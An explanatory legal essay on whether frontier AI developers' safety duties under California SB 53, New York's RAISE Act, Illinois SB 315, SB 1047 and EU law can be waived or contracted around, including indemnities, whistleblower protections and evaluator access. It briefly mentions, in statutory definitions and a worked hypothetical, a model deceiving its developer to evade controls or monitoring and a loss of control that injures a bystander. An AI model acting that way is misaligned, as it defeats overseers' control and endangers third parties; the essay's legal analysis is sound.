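# Mandatory and Waivable Safety Duties for Frontier AI Developers

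## What does it mean for a safety duty to be waivable?

A safety duty is waivable if somebody can release the developer from it without changing the law. Frontier AI safety laws place such duties on companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws typically require a developer to publish a safety framework (a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk), describe each new model on release, and report serious incidents to a public authority. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable duties.

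The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

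Suppose a developer finds an incident involving deception and does not want to report it. A customer, however large, cannot excuse the developer, because the developer does not owe the customer the report. The Office of Emergency Services receives the report, but SB 53 gives it no power to excuse a late one. A contract with a federal agency might excuse the developer in narrow circumstances. The developer could also release itself from California's duty by taking on an equivalent federal one, if the Office has designated one.

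### The vocabulary

Most of the useful terms come from contract law. A default rule applies unless the parties validly choose something else. For example, the law might require a shop that sells a used washing machine to repair it free for a year unless the buyer agrees otherwise. The rule would be mandatory if the shop had to make the repairs whatever the two of them signed. An altering rule sets out what someone must do to leave a default. The law might accept a nod from the buyer, or it might require a signature beside a sentence in large type. Fewer buyers would probably give up their repairs if they had to sign.

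Waiver and opt-out both free the shop from its duty to repair, but they differ in who acts. The buyer waives the duty when she gives up her right to the repair, either at the sale or after the drum has seized. The shop opts out when it drops the duty by its own choice, for example by hanging a notice over the till. The shop cannot waive the repair because the right to it belongs to the buyer.

"Mandatory" also has a looser meaning, the opposite of "voluntary". The California Legislature used it this way in the findings that open SB 53, which noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, found the results uneven, and called for mandatory reporting. In this sense, a default rule is mandatory too, because it is compulsory until someone opts out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, also includes a voluntary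 pledge, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 leading AI companies signed. A company that ignores such a pledge has not opted out of a legal duty, because the pledge did not create one.

### Four kinds of release

"Waivable" can mean that a protected person can give up a right by private contract, that the developer can opt out on its own, that the developer can amend a duty it wrote itself, or that a government can excuse the developer from the duty by agreement. A statute can allow one of these and forbid another.

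Only a person who holds a right can waive it, and the frontier laws give private persons very few rights. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53, and New York and Illinois expressly decline to give private persons a right to sue over violations. Employees are the main exception. SB 53 lets a "covered employee" sue over retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act also bars contracts that prevent these disclosures, so an employer cannot make silence about them a term of employment. An earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, went further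 and would have voided contract terms that waived liability under it.

The clearest opt-out in SB 53 concerns how often developers report. A large frontier developer must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. Three months is the default, and the altering rule lets the developer change it by writing to the Office. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same provision, but the developer must request another schedule and the state office must agree to it, so the developer cannot opt out on its own.

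For incident reports the opt-out is narrower. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated standard then counts as complying with the state's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates the state act. This is closer to a substitution than an exemption, but California could stop receiving reports, since a qualifying federal rule need not require any report to the state. The New York State Senate's version addresses this by requiring developers to send the state copies at the same time as they report to federal authorities. In Illinois, federal compliance can substitute for compliance with the whole act, but *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison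 Foerster, 2026) points out that a federal regime qualifies only if it also requires independent audits.

Staying outside a law's scope differs from opting out, though the result may look the same, because a company that never trains a model above the computing threshold, or keeps its model out of New York altogether, has no duty to opt out of. This route is mostly theoretical for the leading developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as a de facto national standard, on the grounds that developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide.

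A duty that a developer writes for itself and can later amend is the odd case, and contract law has no very good analogue for it. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, so breaching the company's own document breaches state law. The developer may then change the document. If the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve it. Gluck observes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly mandates specific tests. A developer therefore cannot abandon the duty to have a framework covering the ten topics on the statutory list, but it can abandon a particular promise in the framework, such as a commitment to run a certain test before every release. Whether the duty is "mandatory" depends on which of the two is meant. The arrangement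 resembles comply or explain, where a firm either follows a provision or publishes its reasons for departing from it, except that here the developer may publish its explanation some weeks after the departure.

Finally, a government may excuse the developer by agreement. California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal body. The California Legislature had put a similar exception into SB 1047, but that bill kept the duties in force for any use of the model the contract did not cover. The New York and Illinois acts have no such exception. California's exception is strange because it lets a federal agency's contract displace a state rule, even though the developer owes the report to a different body.

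A decision by the Attorney General not to sue is not a waiver, because the developer still had the duty and still broke it. Repeal and federal pre-emption (the displacement of state law by federal law) also differ from waiver, because they remove the rule for everyone it covered.

### Why a public duty has nobody to waive it

The law lets a buyer waive her right to have a washing machine repaired largely because she knows her own circumstances, presumably got a lower price, and bears the consequences herself. A customer who waived a developer's duty to report incidents would be giving up other people's protection. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Most of those people would be third parties who have no contract with the developer and could not know beforehand that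 they were at risk.

Releasing a developer from a safety duty seems easier to defend when the contracting partner is the government rather than a customer. An agency acts for the public, and it might strike a sensible bargain, such as accepting slower reports in return for deeper access to a model. But the public would have trouble checking that bargain. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, and the public is instead due an anonymised, aggregated annual summary starting in January 2027. If an agency had quietly agreed not to receive a report, there would be little trace of it in that summary.

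Contract theory therefore applies only in part. It usually justifies letting people leave a default on the grounds that the parties know their own business and bear the consequences, and this justification mostly fails when the consequences fall on strangers. Its ideas about information apply better. A developer knows more about its models than any regulator does, and the choice of default may affect how much of that knowledge it reveals. A penalty default, for instance, is deliberately unattractive to the better-informed party, so that the party reveals information in order to leave it. The analysis of altering rules, which set out what a party must do to leave a default, also applies, since sending a letter to an agency, publishing a justification and obtaining an agency's consent are very different burdens. No article appears to treat the waivability of AI developers' safety duties directly.

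### The five laws

Most of the definitions in New York's law and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) come from California's SB 53. In all three states, a frontier developer is one that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose corporate group also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table compares these laws with SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, for which the source is CSIS.

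| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, and of some costly fine-tuned versions; operators of large computing clusters | Safety protocol; ability to shut the model down; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm; annual audit; incident reports within 72 hours | Passed August 2024; vetoed September 2024 |
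| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Framework and internal-use risk summaries (large developers); transparency report at each release; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger; employee protections | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts (large developers), and no employee protections | Signed December 2025; in force January 2027 |
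| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus a disclosure statement and an annual independent audit (large developers) | Signed July 2026; in force January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models above a computing threshold lower than the American one, and smaller models by direct designation | Risk assessment and mitigation, a published safety framework, security measures and incident reports tiered by severity, as set out in the accompanying Code of Practice | Enacted June 2024 |

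The reporting deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the deadline can start earlier, once the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company that wants to investigate for a fortnight before calling something an incident therefore has more room to do so under California's wording. Looser wording can thus have some of the effect of a waiver without anyone having to grant one.

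The start dates in Illinois are slightly awkward. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the disclosure statement and employee protections start in 2027, and the framework and audit in 2028. The text gives no separate start date for the duty to publish a transparency report at each release, which suggests that it begins with the act in January 2027. But a large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, and Illinois does not require a framework until a year later. This gap will probably not affect developers that already publish a framework for California.

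The European regime is the broadest in force. CSIS concludes that it covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, than any current American state law. CSIS also finds that the most demanding American bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such prohibition. It requires the developer to describe how it approaches that risk and to follow that description until it publishes a different one.

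## Can private contracts weaken today's frontier AI laws?

A customer cannot release a developer from a duty owed to the state, but contracts can weaken that duty indirectly. A sales contract might require the customer to repay the developer's fines, an employment contract might bar an engineer from calling the Attorney General, and an access agreement might let the developer veto what an outside tester publishes. California forbids some such terms in employment contracts. In contracts with customers and outside testers, whether such terms are enforceable depends mostly on general contract law, which no court appears to have applied to a frontier developer yet.

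### The general rule for customers

The general rule comes from two sections of California's Civil Code, both dating from 1872. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* gives their wording as of January 2026. Section 3513 lets anyone waive the benefit of a law meant solely for them, but a private agreement cannot override a law made for a public reason. Section 1668 condemns contracts meant, directly or indirectly, to exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud, for willful injury to a person or property, or for a "violation of law, whether willful or negligent".

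Section 3513 invalidates the most blatant terms, such as a clause in a customer's contract stating that the developer need not report incidents. Section 1668 matters more in practice because it applies when someone seeks compensation after something has gone wrong.

The leading case is *Whitehead v. City of Oakland* (2025). Before a charity training ride in 2017, Ty Whitehead signed a form releasing the organisers, and any public bodies whose facilities the ride used, from liability for negligence. During the ride, he hit a deep pothole on an Oakland street and suffered a brain injury. The lower courts enforced the release, but the California Supreme Court reversed them, holding that nobody can contract out of liability for negligently breaching a statutory duty that protects public safety. The rule covers private firms as well as cities.

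The court distinguished duties set by statute from those developed by judges, such as the ordinary duty of care. In one of the earlier cases it relied on, a man who had signed a release slipped on a gym's pool deck, where he said the gym had let algae grow. The release defeated his ordinary negligence claim but not his claim that the gym had broken health and safety laws, although both claims concerned the same fall.

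A developer's customer could be in a similar position. SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so a customer that lost money could sue for negligence, arguing that the developer breached the act by ignoring its own published framework. If the court accepted that argument, a release in the sales contract would probably not protect the developer from liability.

The "probably" is there because the California Supreme Court declined to decide whether section 1668 defeats releases for every kind of statutory violation. A concurring opinion added that some statutory rights serve only private interests, and that section 3513 lets people waive those. A developer could argue that SB 53 mostly requires documents, whereas Oakland had to keep a road safe, but this distinction seems weak. In another case the court cited, a fire sprinkler without the audible alarm required by a city ordinance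 flooded a building and damaged the tenants' goods. The tenants' leases waived such claims, but the waiver was no defence if the missing alarm had caused the loss, even though an alarm also only provides information. Proving that a late report or a neglected framework had caused its loss would be harder for a customer than defeating the waiver.

Developers have more freedom to limit their liability by contract where no statute is involved. California courts enforce some releases from ordinary negligence, subject to a test from *Tunkl*, a 1963 case about a hospital that required patients to sign away their claims on admission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the business is of a kind suitable for public regulation, whether it serves any member of the public, whether it has much more bargaining power than the customer, and whether it uses a standard form without letting the customer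 pay more for protection. A release can be invalid even if only some of these features are present. A consumer chatbot's terms of service have several of them. A contract that a large bank negotiated through its own lawyers has fewer, so a court would be more likely to enforce its release from ordinary negligence. Releases from gross negligence are generally unenforceable, regardless of who signed them.

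Many software contracts cap the seller's liability, often at the fees the customer paid, rather than releasing the seller entirely. A week before *Whitehead*, the same court held in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (Liu, 2025) that section 1668 also voids caps on damages for willful injury. A sauce company alleged that its manufacturer had secretly offered to copy its barbecue sauce and sell the copy directly to its main customer. Their contract excluded lost profits, which were the only loss the sauce company had suffered. The manufacturer argued that the two businesses had bargained for this limit and should be bound by it. The court replied that the legislature had not meant to let parties negotiate a price for inflicting willful injury.

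It is less certain whether the ban on caps extends to careless breaches of a statute. Liu cites decisions suggesting that it does, including one about a seller of tomato seed whose warranty limited damages to the purchase price. The seller knew that the seed was not what the label promised, and the court reasoned that a cap would have been void because the law forbade false labelling. SB 53 likewise forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly misdescribed a model's dangers could hardly rely on a cap, since section 1668 also lists fraud. A developer that carelessly missed a deadline has a better argument for enforcing one.

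None of this affects a plain breach of contract. If a developer promises a customer 99.9% availability and delivers less, their contract can limit the damages even for a deliberate breach, subject to the usual rules against unconscionable terms. This could matter when a developer promises a customer that it will run a certain safety test before every release. If the promise appears only in the contract, the developer can cap its liability for skipping the test. If the promise is also in the developer's published framework, skipping the test violates SB 53, and the cap may not be enforceable.

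### The clause that SB 53 left out

The vetoed SB 1047 had its own provision instead of relying on the general rule. Section 22606(c)(1) would have voided any contract term that "seeks to waive, preclude, or burden the enforcement of a liability" under the act, or that shifts the liability to someone in exchange for use of the developer's products.

The verbs cover different kinds of contract terms. A customer "waives" a liability by releasing the developer from it. A promise never to sue would "preclude" enforcement. "Burden" is the broadest verb and could plausibly reach terms that leave a claim alive but make it harder to pursue, such as a duty to pay the developer's legal costs or a very short deadline for complaints. The word "seeks" suggests that a term need not succeed to be covered. The clause expressly included standard-form contracts but was not confined to them, so a customer who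 negotiated a contract with the help of lawyers could not have signed the liability away either.

The provision applied only to liability arising from a violation of the act, so a release from ordinary negligence would still have gone to the *Tunkl* test. Its ban on shifting liability applied only where the other party took on the liability in return for access to the product. Ordinary insurance would still have been allowed, because an insurer takes on liability in return for a premium, as would an indemnity (a promise to cover another's losses) from an investor or a chip supplier.

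A neighbouring provision covered developers that sought the same result through company structure. If a group had purposely and unreasonably structured its affiliates to limit liability, and this would frustrate recovery, the court was to disregard the corporate boundaries and hold the affiliates jointly liable. Without this rule, a developer could have put a risky model into a subsidiary with no money.

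The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) contains neither provision. It does provide that its duties add to those under other law and relieve nobody of them. Sections 1668 and 3513 can therefore still apply, but this wording does not itself void any particular contract term. SB 53 also has smaller penalties for such provisions to protect. A large frontier developer pays at most $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have cost up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained from scratch, that maximum would have exceeded $10 million, because SB 1047 covered only models whose training cost more than $100 million.

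The omission probably matters less for outright releases, which the general rule already handles, than for terms that burden enforcement. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. A business customer may be the first outsider to notice one, but if its contract treats everything about the model's behaviour as confidential, it may keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit. SB 1047's wording would have given the customer a fairly direct answer to such a lawsuit, at least where keeping quiet would have hidden a violation. Under SB 53, the customer would have to argue from section 3513 that a private confidentiality term cannot defeat a public reporting system. That argument is sensible, but a cautious legal department might not want to be the first to make it.

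### Indemnities and insurance

An indemnity leaves the developer liable but requires someone else to pay. Such terms are common. For example, OpenAI's terms of use in 2025 required business users to indemnify the company against third-party claims arising from their use of its services.

The injured person keeps her claim against the developer because she signed nothing. If the customer goes bankrupt, the developer bears the loss. But a developer that expects to recover its losses from customers has less reason to spend money on avoiding them, and the customer who pays usually cannot inspect the model or change how it was trained.

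It is unclear whether Section 1668 stops a developer from making its customers repay its SB 53 fines. The section applies to contracts that exempt a party "directly or indirectly", and Liu reads those words to cover creative provisions that aim at the same effect as a release. On that reading, the repayment clause is an indirect exemption. The developer would argue that it remains fully responsible to the state and that its customers only supply the money. That argument cannot be dismissed, because ordinary liability insurance works in much the same way and is lawful.

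As Liu notes, California does not let insurers cover willful torts, and a developer that deliberately concealed an incident would probably have trouble claiming on a policy. Careless breaches are easier to insure. The state's Insurance Code also bars insurers from paying penalties in criminal cases and in public suits under two consumer-protection chapters, but SB 53 is in neither chapter, so a developer can seemingly insure against an SB 53 penalty for an honest mistake. This is less worrying than a customer indemnity because an insurer can ask about the developer's testing before setting a premium and raise the premium after a claim, while a customer that clicks on standard terms can do neither.

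### New York, Congress and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March 2025, copied the anti-waiver clause in California's SB 1047 almost exactly, along with the provision on company structure. Neither remained by the time both houses passed the bill. The version in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, instead preserves a large developer's freedom to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. The New York State Senate kept a similar provision in the amending text, whose section on violations also has no anti-waiver clause.

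The newer provision protects a developer's ability to argue that someone else caused the harm, an argument the developer could probably have made anyway. It does not make any contract valid. But the bill originally barred developers from shifting liability to their customers, and the final version has this provision instead. Customers in New York therefore have to rely on judge-made limits. One of these, from a 1980 decision that Liu cites, is that a contract cannot limit a firm's liability for intentional misconduct.

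Congress is considering a broader proposal, the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability regime for AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it is with the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *AI LEAD Act*. The National Law Review reports that individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue under it. An anti-waiver clause matters more in a law like this, because individuals would have claims they could waive.

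Title II of the U.S. Congress's *AI LEAD Act* is titled "Unconscionable liability limitations". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, it would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive any right, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability. It would cover contracts between developers and deployers (the businesses and people who use an AI system), and contracts either makes with consumers. It would also protect state-law claims for harm caused by an AI system, whereas SB 1047 protected only liability under SB 1047 itself. However, the word "unreasonably" leaves room for reasonable caps, and lawyers would dispute its meaning for years.

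The bill also requires developers to indemnify deployers, the reverse of the usual customer contract. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Leake & Andersson, explains that a deployer may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then recover from the developer whatever share was the developer's fault. That right may be worth little against an insolvent company, but a contract that made the deployer waive it would conflict with Title II.

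The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which is separate from the AI Act, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person, even if the terms are reasonable or the buyer was well advised. But the directive compensates only natural persons, for harms such as injury, loss of data, and damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use. A company whose business stopped for a week because of a faulty model has no claim under it, so national contract law still governs a cap on that loss. The directive also does not cover fines under the AI Act.

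### Employees

Employees are in a stronger position than customers under SB 53 because of recent events at OpenAI. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and had told them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. The agreements also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. After the report, OpenAI apologised, said it would not take anyone's vested equity, and released former employees from the terms. Even without a lawsuit, the threat had probably been effective against people who had most of their savings in company shares.

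Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The ban on enforcement also covers agreements that employees signed before the act took effect. The employee needs reasonable cause for the report, and the danger must be specific and substantial, but it need not involve a breach of any law.

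Section 1107.1 protects an employee who reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, or, within the company, to a superior or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, outside researchers or the general public. The section would therefore have struck out only the part of a promise like OpenAI's that stopped employees from reporting to the permitted recipients.

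The larger gap is that the section covers only staff with responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes an engineer who builds data centres, and perhaps a researcher who trains models but has no formal safety role, although either might well see something alarming. The California Legislature's earlier definition, in SB 1047, was much broader. It covered all employees and corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. The New York bill as introduced had a similar definition, but it later lost its employee section together with the anti-waiver clause.

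California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills some of the gap. The California Legislature stated that SB 53 does not limit it, including where employees outside the safety team report violations of the act. But section 1102.5 covers disclosures of violations of law. The data centre engineer therefore has protection if he reports that the developer missed a reporting deadline, but much less if he reports a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule. This is a problem because the law in this field mostly requires developers to follow documents that they wrote themselves, so a dangerous practice may well be lawful.

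An employer might try to make employees waive the right to sue over retaliation, rather than the right to speak. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide to California employment law, lists among the agreements the state restricts any waiver of a Labor Code right, forum or procedure that an employer imposes as a condition of employment or of an employment benefit. Section 1107.1 is in the Labor Code, so the restriction covers waivers of rights under that section. However, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that federal arbitration law overrides the restriction for arbitration agreements. A developer may therefore still be able to move a whistleblower's lawsuit from open court to private arbitration.

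The closest federal model is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011. It forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects people in any job, and "impede" seems a lower bar than SB 53's "prevents". In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form used in internal investigations, though the SEC knew of nobody the form had silenced. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke the same rule. But the rule covers only communications about possible securities violations, and a model's deception of its developer's monitoring is not obviously a securities violation unless the company has misled investors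 about it.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI whistleblowers under federal law. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and they could not waive its protections by contract, including by agreeing to arbitrate future disputes. Both features would close gaps in California's law.

### Outside evaluators

Developers often give outside organisations early access to a model to test it for dangerous abilities. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its report on each new model must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. But the act gives evaluators no right to publish anything. Giving an outsider a model mainly for evaluation also does not count as deployment, so early access alone does not oblige the developer to release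 a report.

Contracts therefore determine what evaluators may publish. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of frontier models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said this was not true of any other report on its website. Readers know about the condition only because METR disclosed it. Some review is reasonable, since an evaluator might otherwise publish a trade secret or instructions for misuse. But the power to approve a report goes further than the power to remove secrets, because it also lets the developer withhold conclusions.

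Researchers without an access agreement work under the ordinary terms of service. OpenAI's terms in 2025 prohibited users from bypassing its protective measures or safety mitigations. Testing whether a safeguard works requires trying to bypass it, so a researcher who runs the test breaches the contract and may lose the account. The terms can discourage publication without mentioning it, because published results would be evidence of the breach.

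An evaluator that finds something serious can use the public reporting channel at the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 does not protect it if the developer then sues for breach of confidence or withdraws access. SB 1047 defined "employee" to include contractors who assess the risk of critical harm, so a developer could not have stopped an evaluator under contract from going to the Attorney General. The legislature later narrowed the definition to certain employees, which excluded these contractors. A developer that quoted only the reassuring half of an evaluation might break the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only someone who knew about the other half could detect the violation.

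### One clause, tested under each law

Suppose a warehouse company buys access to a frontier model under these terms: "The customer will bear all liability under any statute arising from the model, and will reimburse the developer for anything the developer has to pay." The developer loses control of the model while the model is running the warehouse's machinery, and a passer-by is badly hurt. The developer reports this critical safety incident after 40 days. The state seeks a penalty for the late report, and the passer-by sues the developer for her injuries. The developer asks the warehouse company to cover both the penalty and any damages.

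Under every law in the table, the clause doesn't reduce what the developer owes the state or the passer-by, because neither of them agreed to it. The table shows whether the developer could then make its customer pay.

| Law | Penalty for the late report | Damages for the passer-by |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No; the clause is void | No, if the damages arise from a breach of the act; otherwise general law |
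| SB 53 | Doubtful under section 1668; untested | Possible for ordinary negligence; doubtful if the claim rests on a statutory breach; not for willful injury |
| RAISE Act as introduced | No; the clause is void | As under SB 1047 |
| RAISE Act as amended | Depends on New York case law | Depends on New York case law |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Probably outside the bill, which concerns harm | Probably not |
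| EU Product Liability Directive | Outside the directive | Possible between the two companies, under national law |

The answer in the SB 53 row is the least settled. The warehouse company's best argument is that the late report was a "violation of law" and that the clause indirectly exempts the developer from it. A court would probably be receptive to this argument if the developer had delayed on purpose. The result is hard to predict if an employee had misread the deadline, because the developer could then compare the clause to insurance.

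Whether the clause is enforceable for the passer-by's damages depends largely on why the developer lost control. If its framework promised a monitoring system that it never switched on, her claim rests partly on a breach of SB 53, and the clause has the same problem as the release at the gym. If the developer followed its framework but was careless in a way the framework did not mention, the claim is one of ordinary negligence, and two businesses can generally decide between themselves who pays for that. A vaguer framework therefore also makes the developer's indemnity more enforceable.

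Drafters have little reason to moderate their terms while the law is unsettled. The sauce manufacturer's contract introduced its limit on liability with the words "To the extent allowed by applicable law", and Whitehead's release form had a similar opening. This wording lets a developer claim the broadest protection and lose only the part that a court strikes out, while a customer that never goes to court bears all the losses the contract assigns to it. SB 1047 would not have changed this, because it would have made such terms void without penalising developers for writing them. The employment rules are stricter. SB 53 prohibits a developer from even entering into a contract that silences a covered employee, and Seyfarth notes that a California employer must not require staff to agree in writing to any condition the employer knows is unlawful.

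## When should the law forbid a waiver?

An anti-waiver clause like the one in SB 1047 overrides even a contract that satisfies everyone who signed it, and that needs some justification. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner gave the two standard ones in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), a founding article in the economics of default rules. The law may make a rule mandatory to protect people outside the contract, who bear some of its effects without having a say in it, or to protect people inside the contract who cannot look after themselves. (A legislator may also want to draw information out of developers, but that is a reason to choose an unattractive default and let them leave it.)

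*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways to protect an entitlement, meaning anything the state will enforce for someone, such as quiet or clean air. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may destroy it without the holder's consent if they pay a value set by the state. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not give it up, even to a willing buyer. The same house can have all three kinds of protection. A neighbour must buy it at a price the owner accepts, the government may take it at an official valuation, and a sale does not count if the owner was drunk when he agreed.

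Inalienability therefore comes in degrees. For example, a statute can void a waiver signed before an accident but let the victim settle her claim afterwards, when she knows how badly she was hurt.

### One audit at two prices

Suppose the law requires an audit of a model before a developer supplies it to a business customer. The audit costs $4 million and prevents $10 million in expected harm (possible losses multiplied by their probability). The customer would bear $1 million of that harm, and strangers, who for now cannot recover their losses, would bear the other $9 million.

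The customer will waive the audit if the law allows it. The developer saves 4 and can offer, say, 2 off the price. The customer gives up protection worth 1, so it comes out 1 ahead. Both companies gain and neither has deceived the other, but society is 6 worse off. In a second case, the audit costs 12 and everything else stays the same.

| Effect of waiving the audit | Audit costs 4 | Audit costs 12 |
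|---|---|---|
| Developer (saves the cost, gives a discount of 2) | +2 | +10 |
| Customer (gets the discount, bears harm of 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Strangers | −9 | −9 |
| Society | −6 | +2 |

At the higher cost, a mandatory rule wastes 2, because it makes the developer spend 12 to prevent harm of 10. With a waiver, the two companies gain 11 between them, but the strangers still lose 9. Calabresi and Melamed count a change as efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The waiver meets that test, although nothing in the example requires the companies to compensate the strangers.

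A legislator choosing between these rules does not need to know the exact cost of the audit. The developer and the customer will drop it whenever it costs more than 1, because that is all the harm either of them bears. Dropping it is better for society only if it costs more than 10. A mandatory rule therefore does good when the audit costs between 1 and 10. The rule wastes money above 10 and makes no difference below 1, where the customer would want the audit anyway.

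The width of that range depends on who gets hurt. If the customer bore 9 and strangers only 1, the companies would keep any audit that cost less than 9, and a mandatory rule would help only when an audit cost between 9 and 10. Since most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers, the companies will usually value an audit far too low.

The legislator may not even know whether the cost is above or below 10. If it could be either 4 or 12, a mandatory rule gains 6 in one case and loses 2 in the other, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the lower cost is greater than one in four. The harm is harder to estimate than the cost, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which anyone could tell a 0.9% chance of disaster from a 0.1% chance. The strangers' 9 might come from removing a 0.9% chance of a $1 billion disaster. If the audit removes only a 0.1% chance, the strangers' share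 falls to 1 and the total to 2, and an audit that costs 4 is not worth its cost.

### When the signer is the one who gets hurt

The same loss can arise even when no strangers are harmed. Suppose the audit again costs 4, but the customer bears the whole harm of 10. A well-informed customer would want a discount of at least 10 for giving up the audit, and the developer would never offer more than 4, so the audit takes place. But suppose the customer believes the model could cause it only 2 in harm, and accepts a discount of 3. The developer gains 1, the customer loses 7, and society is again 6 worse off.

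Better information would solve the problem in this case, because a customer who knew the truth would refuse to sign. When the problem is weak consent, a legislator can often make the altering rule stricter instead of making the duty mandatory, for instance by requiring the developer to show the customer its test results before she signs. That would not protect third parties, as in the earlier case, where the customer already knew the truth and the harm fell on other people.

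Duties to disclose are awkward to waive even when only the customer is at risk, because she has to decide that she doesn't need a report on a model's dangers without having read it.

Consent can also fail under pressure, as it probably did for the departing OpenAI staff who risked losing their vested equity if they didn't sign. An engineer who agrees to stay silent because she cannot afford to refuse gives up something valuable, and the public may lose a warning. Both justifications therefore support SB 53's ban on contracts that silence covered employees, which makes it easier to defend than almost any other mandatory rule in the field.

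### The case for leaving it to contract

People who favour freedom of contract mostly accept the point about strangers in principle. In *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott argue that the state should follow companies' own preferences about the rules for their contracts, but only "when externalities are absent", meaning when the deal does not affect anyone outside it. The disagreement over AI is mostly about how much of the harm falls on outsiders, and whether a mandatory rule would deal with that harm better than the alternatives.

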